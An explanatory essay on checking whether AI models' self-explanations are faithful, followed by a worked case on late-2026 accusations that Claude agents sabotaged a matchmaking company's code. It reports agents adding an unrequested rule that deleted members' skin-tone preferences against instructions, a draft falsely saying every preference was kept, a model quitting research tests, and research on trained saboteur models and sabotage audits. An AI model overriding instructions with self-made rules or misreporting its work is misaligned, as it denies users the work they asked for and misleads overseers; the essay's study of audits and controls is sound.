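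A prediction test would struggle to catch this, because the model's account predicts its answers correctly while misdescribing how it finds them. If a checker changed 36 to 37, the schoolbook account would predict 96, and the model would presumably give 96. Only examining the model's internals, or perhaps the pattern of its errors on harder sums, could show which method it uses.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave a model candidate answers to a quiz question, each with a short profile. The model chose one, then named another it had ruled out and said what that answer's profile lacked. Rastogi tested this stated reason by supplying whatever the model said was missing.

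In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*. Its only stated reason for ruling that film out was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a false sentence to the profile stating that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

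Other cases were less clear. Rastogi ran the experiment with three groups of questions and models, and counted the questions where only one of the two sentences led the model to choose the edited option.

| Group | Only the missing fact did | Only the irrelevant sentence did | Passed correction for 12 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| Three further models, four options | 10 | 6 | No |
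| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 | No |

A split of 25 to 7 gives a sign-test probability of about 0.002 on its own, or 0.021 after Rastogi's correction for making 12 comparisons. The split covers only 32 of the roughly 380 usable questions in the first group. On the rest, more than 90 per cent, it made no difference which sentence the model saw.

The clearest result came from the irrelevant sentence. In the six-option group, it changed the model's choice more often when attached to the option the model had ruled out than when attached to one the model had not mentioned, by 36 questions to 9. The model may treat the rejected option as its runner-up, so that almost any alteration to that option can change its choice. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, Rastogi would have attributed part of this effect to the stated reason.

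About 32 per cent of the model's specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Checking the profile was enough to find these errors without an experiment.

The study does not establish whether a stated reason caused the original decision. It used small open models, and Rastogi notes that the added facts and the irrelevant sentences differed in fluency, which may account for some of the effect. The scoring program also at first mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1 per cent of the responses that could be checked. Without a correction, there would have been six positive results instead of four. A checker who uses software to score answers should also read a sample of them.

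### Stated reasons that informed

Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own decisions help others predict what they will decide in similar cases. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short description, made a two-way decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and explained it. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the model would decide on an altered input. This was usually another record from the same data that differed in at most two features. The test covered 7,000 pairs of records.

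Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11 to 36.5 per cent). For the best models, the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model swerved and hit the men again, although its stated principle predicted that it would let the car continue. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

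The researchers called an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 per cent for the leading ones. Some of these failures occurred because the models answered inconsistently, and no explanation could make a random choice predictable. But when the researchers measured this inconsistency in two models, it accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

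Mayne and colleagues also compared each explanation with a rival account, as in the fourth step of the test. They replaced a model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
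| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those written by another model, even a stronger one. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, although those models had no access to what happened inside the target. This suggests that most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why anyone would make that decision.

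The chatbot's account of the search assistant may help an observer predict which pages the assistant cites and still be an outsider's good guess. The journalist therefore could not conclude from success on this test that the chatbot had information about the company's code.

Most people ask a chatbot for its reasons after it has answered, which may be the least informative time to ask. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several kinds of explanation from three small open models. Each model answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5-mini then tried to predict how the model would answer a different question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

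| What the predictor saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| A fixed phrase naming the sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A fixed phrase naming the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

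Hong and Roth found the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and seeing how the answer changed. The plain phrase "the model mainly relies on the following sentences" helped the predictor several times as much as a fluent version written by GPT-4o-mini, though readers might well prefer the fluent one.

Much of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage. The reasoning restates facts from the passage, and those facts can help the predictor with any other question about it. Given the reasoning of one model, Llama-3-8B, the predictor improved by 24 points on Llama's own answers and by about 18 points on the other two models' answers.

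These studies mostly used language models as observers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with human users and model judges. Mayne and colleagues report that its findings were also positive.

Making an explanation more appealing can make it less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. Larger models' edits changed the decision more often. One style of prompt led to smaller edits that matched human explanations more closely but were less likely to change the model's decision.

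### How both sets of results can hold

The positive results are averages, so many of the explanations could still be misleading. If an account improves 17 predictions and worsens 8, a reader who relies on it will usually predict better but sometimes worse.

The experiments also involved different kinds of cause. Turpin and colleagues planted a cause that no sensible explanation of a medical answer would include, which was that the last few answers were also (A). The models that Mayne and colleagues tested were deciding from features such as chest pain and age, which any reasonable explanation of a heart diagnosis would include. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people's explanations are right when the real cause is the obvious one. If this also holds for models, it fits both results and would explain why outsiders' explanations did nearly as well.

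Training experiments also suggest that good results with one kind of cause may be weak evidence about results with another. Karvonen and colleagues report on a method by Hase and Potts for training models to give more faithful explanations. The method produced a gain of 35 percentage points when the cause was a hint planted in the prompt, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

The addition example differs from both because the model's explanation failed only as a description of its internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues make this distinction explicit by treating an explanation as a claim about behaviour that someone can test by changing the input. The journalist mostly needs that kind of explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the search assistant's code contains a fixed cutoff needs a description of the internal computation, and experiments on inputs can only rule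 out some of the possibilities.

A checker should therefore look for evidence on the kind of question at hand. For example, Claude 4.5's explanations of medical classifications were informative, but this is weak support for an agent's explanation of why it deleted a database.

### Explaining a different model

A model that explains another model lacks whatever self-knowledge the target may have. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters by training several models to explain the same target.

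The researchers set three tasks. The first was to describe what kind of text activates a particular internal feature. The second was to predict how replacing some of the target's activations with those from a different sentence would change its output. The third was to predict whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" would change the target's answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct answers came from other interpretability methods or from making the change and recording the result.

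For the second and third tasks, the target was the open model Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were exactly right.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

A model trained to explain itself did better than a different model with the same training. On the first task, where the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model gave the target's own descriptions 76.2 out of 100. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower despite being almost nine times as large. It got 63.9, or 74.1 when Li and colleagues first aligned its activations with the target's. But two close relatives of the target scored about 77. The advantage therefore seems to come from having internals similar to the target's, which a different model can also have.

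The phrase "explaining itself" is also slightly imprecise here. The researchers trained a copy of the target and left the original unchanged, so after training the two were different models.

The bottom row of the table is closest to ordinary use. Without special training, Qwen3-8B could hardly explain the effects of these changes, and it predicted that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. The journalist's chatbot is in an even weaker position, because it has no training for the task, has no access to the rival assistant's activations, and may have little in common with the model inside that assistant. Li and colleagues recommend checking even trained explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

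### Putting activations into words

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also feed its activations to a second model that describes them in words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) surveys these methods. Some insert the activations into an unmodified model and prompt it to describe what they encode. Others train the describing model, and a few add a small translating network so the describing model can read activations from a different kind of model.

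One recent method, the natural language autoencoder, trains two models together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the greater the reward for the description. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions during this stage, but the descriptions don't have to be true either, because the reward depends only on how well they help the second model reconstruct the activation.

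Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four such systems that Anthropic had released in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In one example from such a system, the target model had read that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

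The researchers used a language model to split each description into claims and compare them with the text the target had read. Across the four systems, between 76.3 and 92.6 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text.

The descriptions were still useful. A judge that saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates 96.6 to 99 per cent of the time. It also answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79.4 to 85.7 per cent accuracy. Despite the false names in the Jonn Hart description, a reader could still learn from it that the text concerned a stage name.

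The inventors of the method found that made-up detail remained substantial and did not fall with training. Lek and colleagues report that the inventors had expected it to fall, since removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, made-up detail increased as the reconstructions improved. Their variant, which rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible activations, slowed this increase while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

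The 75 per cent figure needs some caution because it measures support only in the text the target had read. A model's activations can also carry information that is not in the text, such as an expectation of what comes next, and an accurate claim about that information would still count as unsupported. The three invented names, however, are very unlikely to be accurate claims of this kind.

The finding also shows the limit of scoring an account as a whole. An account can improve an observer's predictions even when most of its claims are unsupported, because the observer benefits from the accurate claims and may ignore the rest. A good overall score therefore doesn't justify quoting any particular detail.

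Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two others that read activations. Their predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone, and neither did GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies are compatible because the judge in the first never saw the original text, so any true detail in the description could give it new information, whereas the predictor in the second had already read the conversation. The tools' output often included the feature in question and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's output explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour.

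### Running the method where there is nothing to explain

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. A scan contains thousands of small regions, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

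*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same problem. Its example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers in place of its trained weights, so the network has learned nothing. When 300 sentences from film reviews were run through it, activity in several parts of the network matched whether a review was positive or negative closely enough to pass the usual statistical threshold. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

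A correction for the number of tests removes the first result, as it would have for the salmon. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network's activations still carry information about the input words. Someone can extract the sentiment from those activations even though the network has not learned to recognise or use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running every method on both the trained network and a randomised copy, and counting only the difference between the results as evidence for the explanation.

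The paper also notes that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well, a deeper problem that this control does not solve. Large networks often contain more than one pathway that could produce a behaviour on its own, so even an experiment on the internals may support two different explanations. More varied experiments can rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one.

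The journalist can't randomise the weights of a commercial product, but can apply the same idea to the chatbot's explanations. A short script could pick three articles at random from each of 20 lists of ten. The journalist would then give the chatbot the lists and the picks, say that they came from a search assistant, and ask how the assistant chooses. Because the picks are random, any scoring formula the chatbot offers is a confabulation. If it offers one, its formula for the real assistant is less credible too.

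The whole scoring procedure should go through the same control. The journalist can have the script make random picks from new lists and ask an observer to predict them with and without the chatbot's formula. Since the picks are random, the formula can help only by luck. If the observer's accuracy rises well beyond what the sign test allows for chance, something is wrong with the test. For example, the chatbot may have written its account after seeing the answers.

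## A worked example: did Claude sabotage its users' code?

In late November 2026, software developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging their code. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the AI matchmaking company Keeper, made the most detailed accusation and published logs to support it. His evidence supports the claim that Claude added a rule contrary to Keeper's instructions, but it does not show that Claude meant to harm the company or that Anthropic trained it to.

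### What the users reported

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the fullest account. On the night of 26 November, after days of posts about Claude damaging machine-learning projects, a pixel artist who posts as Astropulse compared sprites, the small images used in games, from two image models he was building. The model Claude had worked on still drew broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's new Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples.

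The next morning, Kozloski wrote that he had asked Neon to audit Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had silently added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ. When asked how he had worded the request, Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code.

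Hours later he published four redacted exhibits and a timeline. One of his engineers had taken the material from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code history, and Neon had summarised it. Several Claude agents had worked on the task, including helpers that each handled one part of it.

| Date | What happened, according to Kozloski |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer tells Claude to test every preference about looks that members list, including skin tone |
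| 20 October | Keeper's machine-learning lead says to keep every preference unless it hurts accuracy, and Claude agrees. An hour later, a helper agent shelves ethnicity as a "protected trait". Half an hour after that, another adds skin tone |
| 22 October | Claude tells the engineer that skin-tone preferences will stay. Hours later, a review agent says a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them |
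| 19 November | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is in. Eleven minutes later, it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable preferences about looks left |
| 20 November | Another agent applies the rule to a new task |

Keeper says about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code dropped a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the request for blue eyes as well.

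Other complaints followed. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law and broken ad tracking for 60 per cent of his test players. He counted 58 such policies in his game, but a screenshot from his audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, said that Claude models sabotage AI research at every stage. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that he also has a contract with Anthropic.

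Some users also quoted Claude's own statements as evidence against it. One pressed it about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop." AI Central's *AI Sabotage by Claude* reposts an account from a man who found that Claude had stopped his home security software from describing people's ethnicity, age or gender. When he confronted Claude, it told him the error was treating this "as its own call to make".

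Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied late on 27 November that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task.

### Four claims in one accusation

"Sabotage" combines at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
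| Claude added a rule against instructions | Stands | The full, unredacted instructions |
| Claude told Keeper's staff otherwise | Stands in part, but "silently" fails | Whether anyone sent the draft of 19 November, and what Claude had in its context when it wrote it |
| Claude intended the harm | Open | The agents' written reasoning, and repeat runs of the task |
| Anthropic trained Claude to do it | Fails on the evidence offered | Training records, or tests by outsiders |

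Neon made its first report after auditing Keeper's codebase. Code can show that a rule exists, but it contains no record of motives or of how Anthropic trained a model. Neon therefore had a possible basis for its claim about the rule, but very little for its claims about motives and training.

### Was there a rule against instructions?

The exhibits include the change to Keeper's live code, which lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author and puts skin tone in a list named `PROTECTED_FIELDS`. Another exhibit is a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code) in which the preference for light skin and blue eyes disappears. These are better evidence than Neon's audit because a programmer can read them without relying on anyone's summary.

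The lead had allowed one exception, for preferences that hurt accuracy. But the helper agent's stated reason was that ethnicity was a "protected trait", so the exception doesn't seem to cover what it did.

Some critics replied that Keeper's engineers had ignored a request for permission, citing a log line with the words "unless you say yes". Kozloski says that line was about a different question, and that Claude's stated default was to keep members' written preferences. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* describes a log entry from 22 October in which the restriction would remain unless the team lead approved a change. It also gives a different version of the lead's instruction, in which the lead asked for members' ethnicities to be included in the model. The exact wording matters because a member's own ethnicity is different data from their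 preference about other people.

Both articles depend on Kozloski's exhibits, so they count as one source. He did invite two people to check the logs, and offered to share his screen with independent researchers. One of the two, who posts as Crémieux, disputed the word "silently" but quoted Claude's statement that the fix dropped the preferences. Arbus's explanation also fits this claim, since an agent would have to make a rule of its own before becoming attached to it.

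### Did Claude tell Keeper's staff otherwise?

Claude gave Keeper's staff both true and false information. On 22 October it told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, and a few hours later they were gone. When it shortened a Slack update for the leadership, it kept the mention of ethnicity but left out skin tone. It also described the deletion as part of fixing "two real problems".

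But according to Crémieux, Claude told the engineer on the same day that "the fix drops those preferences". The summary submitted with the code for review also mentioned this in one line. Kozloski answered that no human had read every line of the code, at a company that ships about a million lines a week. That explains why nobody noticed, but Claude did not hide the change completely.

The draft of 19 November is harder to judge. Kozloski accuses Claude of lying to the lead when it knew that the preferences were missing. But in his timeline, Claude noted the missing preferences eleven minutes after writing the draft. Another agent had made the deletion four weeks earlier, and the agent that wrote the draft may not have had that in its context. The full log should show what that agent had read and whether Claude corrected the draft. If Claude found the problem and didn't correct the draft,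 Kozloski's accusation is much stronger.

### What a leading audit is worth

The word "intentionally" comes from Neon, but Kozloski's request had suggested it by naming both the offence and the suspect. Another developer, who posts as Wappy, asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon labelled 142 of 413 code changes "security theater". Wappy could not know whether 142 was a high number without running the same request on another developer's work.

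Suppose an auditor with a leading question flags 90 per cent of sabotaged changes and 30 per cent of innocent ones, and that 1 per cent of all changes are sabotaged. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured Neon's rates. In 10,000 changes, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |

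Only 90 of the 3,060 flagged changes are sabotaged, so the probability that a flagged change is sabotage is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.03$$

A flag raises the probability that a change is sabotage from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, so a flagged change is still almost certainly not sabotage. Even if 10 per cent of all changes were sabotage, only a quarter of flagged changes would be.

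An audit of a whole codebase will also nearly always flag something, even if every change is innocent. If each innocent change has an independent 30 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of ten is flagged is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$.

A flag can still be worth checking. Neon's report led Kozloski's engineer to the skin-tone rule, and the code and logs now support that claim independently of the report. The IQ claim still depends on the audit alone, since Mint notes that Kozloski had not released the logs for it.

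### Did Claude intend the harm?

An agent did delete the preferences on purpose, in the sense that it wrote code to do so and the log records a reason. That doesn't show that it was trying to damage Keeper's product. If it removed skin tone because it considered the trait legally or morally sensitive, it overrode its instructions but may have thought the change was an improvement.

Kozloski calls the rule ideological, and the label "protected trait" gives him some support. But the same code dropped preferences that mentioned features the model doesn't track, such as freckles, and ideology doesn't easily explain that. The agents also put the rule in plainly named code, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to hide sabotage. Neither point rules out a harmful motive, because a saboteur can be careless.

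Claude's admissions add almost nothing to the evidence. When Claude called the Keeper case sabotage, it was commenting on a story a user had brought to it, and it added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive". Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, argued that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise, even for a good decision. According to Soha, Breunig also called questioning a chatbot after a frustrating session a poor way to find faults. Research on sycophancy supports his point about apologies. The man with the security cameras has a better case than his quotation suggests, because he can show the altered code.

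Astropulse's comparison might show that Claude did worse work, but not why. He published only one run for each system. Arbus objected that the comparison was not side by side, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon could build on Claude's work and avoid its mistakes. A fairer test would give both systems the same starting files and instructions, and repeat each run several times. Arbus asked for the session IDs, and Astropulse answered that he was "collecting a packet".

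Anthropic's explanation, overcaution, also needs evidence. It fits the entry of 20 November, when another agent treated the rule as settled, and Wappy's complaint that later Claude sessions treated earlier limits as fixed. But attachment to an existing rule explains only why the rule lasted, not why the first agent made it. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, notes that the company attributes only some of the reports to overcaution.

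Keeper could test these explanations in a copy of its code. It could run the October task 30 times unchanged and 30 times with "hair length" in place of "skin tone". If Claude deletes only the skin-tone preferences, the cause is probably the trait's sensitivity, because an agent trying to spoil the matchmaking model would have no obvious reason to spare hair length. Keeper could also give every helper agent the lead's full instruction. If the deletions then stop, the original helpers may have deleted the preferences because they lacked that instruction.

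*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models sabotaging code while acting as autonomous agents. These cases show that deliberate sabotage is possible, which makes Kozloski's suspicion worth testing, but they aren't evidence about what happened at Keeper.

### Did Anthropic train Claude to do it?

People had reasons to suspect Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a new model. The model's system card described measures to make Claude less effective at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Unlike the limits on cybersecurity and biology, these measures "will not be visible to the user".

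*Behold Mythos!* lists the methods named in the card, which included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations and adjusting a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The policy was public from the first day, but users could not tell when it applied. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement listed the three visible kinds of limit and omitted this one.

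Researchers called the policy secret sabotage, and Anthropic reversed it on 10 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said it could target invisible limits more narrowly and release the model sooner. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The episode followed Claude Code's decline in the spring, which Anthropic blamed on engineering missteps, Nolan reported.

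Kevin Bass, one of the November accusers, posted the June card as proof that Anthropic admits to sabotaging AI work. The card is genuine but out of date. According to Freedom Bunker, the original is still on Anthropic's site without a note of the later changes. Anthropic's revised card has a changelog that records the switch to a visible fallback, but someone who found only the original wouldn't learn that the policy had lasted two days.

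Anthropic also limited a newer model, Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by 11 November, two weeks before the accusations spread. Anthropic used training to reduce some of the model's abilities that could speed up AI development, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which refers to TechCrunch's report of the dispute. Anthropic claims in its documentation that ordinary programming is unaffected, and Arbus distinguishes a limited ability from secret damage to a project.

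That distinction is sound in principle, but it may not help a user much. If a model is worse at machine-learning research and its output doesn't disclose this, it can unintentionally waste days of someone's time. Breunig thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the leading edge of AI, and cited the limits on Fable 5.2 as a reason.

Neither policy explains the Keeper case. The June limits had ended four months before the skin-tone rule appeared, and they concerned developing large language models, not dating preferences. The model named in the live code is Opus 5.5, which Arbus says did not have Fable 5.2's training changes. He adds that overcaution also occurs in that model and in Anthropic's internal work.

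Arbus denied that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage work, but training could still have made it overcautious by accident. His statement that the company is "not in the practice of" disrupting users' work is weaker than saying it never does, a claim he could no longer make after June. Outsiders cannot inspect the training, so his denial does not disprove the accusation. The accusation fails because its supporters offered no relevant evidence.

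The complaints about AI research are less settled than Keeper's. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. If some of these users were running Fable 5.2, its disclosed limits could have affected their results. The first step is to check which model each session used.

Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests, and attributes the figure to Anthropic's system card. The figure is unconfirmed until a checker has matched it to the card. The checker should also find out how many tests there were, what counted as quitting, and how often earlier models did the same. Even if the figure is correct, quitting early is a different fault from adding a rule nobody asked for,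 and Mythos 5.2 is not the model named in Keeper's code.

### A better audit

Keeper could have asked Neon a neutral question about each change:

> Compare this change with the instructions for it. List anything it does that the instructions do not call for, and quote both the code and the instruction. "Nothing" is a complete answer.

This request leaves out both Claude and sabotage. The auditor can also fulfill it by reading the files, but can't find intent in the code.

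Before the audit, an engineer should remove authors' names and any lines that credit an AI model, then mix Claude's changes with changes by other models and by staff. Neon might still recognise Claude's style, so the engineer can ask it afterwards to guess who wrote each change. If it guesses well, these steps did not hide the authorship.

The mix also needs negative controls, meaning changes that a person has checked line by line against the instructions and found faultless. The engineer should plant an unrequested rule in some other changes to see how often the auditor misses a real problem.

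Suppose the new audit catches 80 per cent of sabotaged changes and flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. With 1 per cent of changes sabotaged, a flag is then right about 45 per cent of the time:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.45$$

The new audit misses more sabotage than the leading one but is far more informative, because it flags 179 of every 10,000 changes, few enough for people to read, while the leading one flags 3,060.

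The flag rate for other authors also matters. If the auditor flags 31 of 100 changes by Claude and 29 of 100 by everyone else, the flags probably reflect the auditor's habits or the difficulty of the work. If it flags only 4 of 100 by everyone else, Claude has a problem, though the audit still could not show whether the cause was overcaution, lost instructions or intent.

### Testing an audit on known saboteurs

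*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic had already run. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign versions as negative controls. An automated auditor tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does similar reviews before Anthropic releases a model, had two hours to work out which versions were saboteurs.

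He identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in 10 if they knew there were three saboteurs and picked three at random. His score is therefore less impressive than his reading of the evidence, which included models writing in their private reasoning that they had a hidden goal.

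The automated auditor exposed only one of the three models on its own. It had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of results. Bowman caught those two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. Keeper's timeline was also an AI summary of a long record, so an outside checker should ask for the entries behind it.

The results for the benign models are the most useful for judging Neon's audit. Treutlein and colleagues asked a model to identify any flaws, however subtle, that could indicate sabotage, and it found some in the benign models' work too. It never flagged the benign models when asked for clear signs that a mistake could not explain, such as stated intent. Kozloski asked for "subtle sabotage", which is close to the first request, and he had no benign code for comparison.

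The experiment doesn't clear Claude of the November accusations. The saboteurs made no special effort to hide, and their targets were Anthropic's projects, not a customer's dating app. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose bad work looks like honest mistakes, the kind of sabotage Astropulse describes. They suggest comparing a model's average performance across many tasks instead of searching single transcripts for proof.

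Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for benchmarks or audits by third parties to show that Claude doesn't sabotage machine-learning research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes a test that could be adapted for this. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Claude models and GPT-5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, because a model that can might behave well only when tested. Meeting Verdon's request would require running the same kind of test on current models with ordinary customers' projects.
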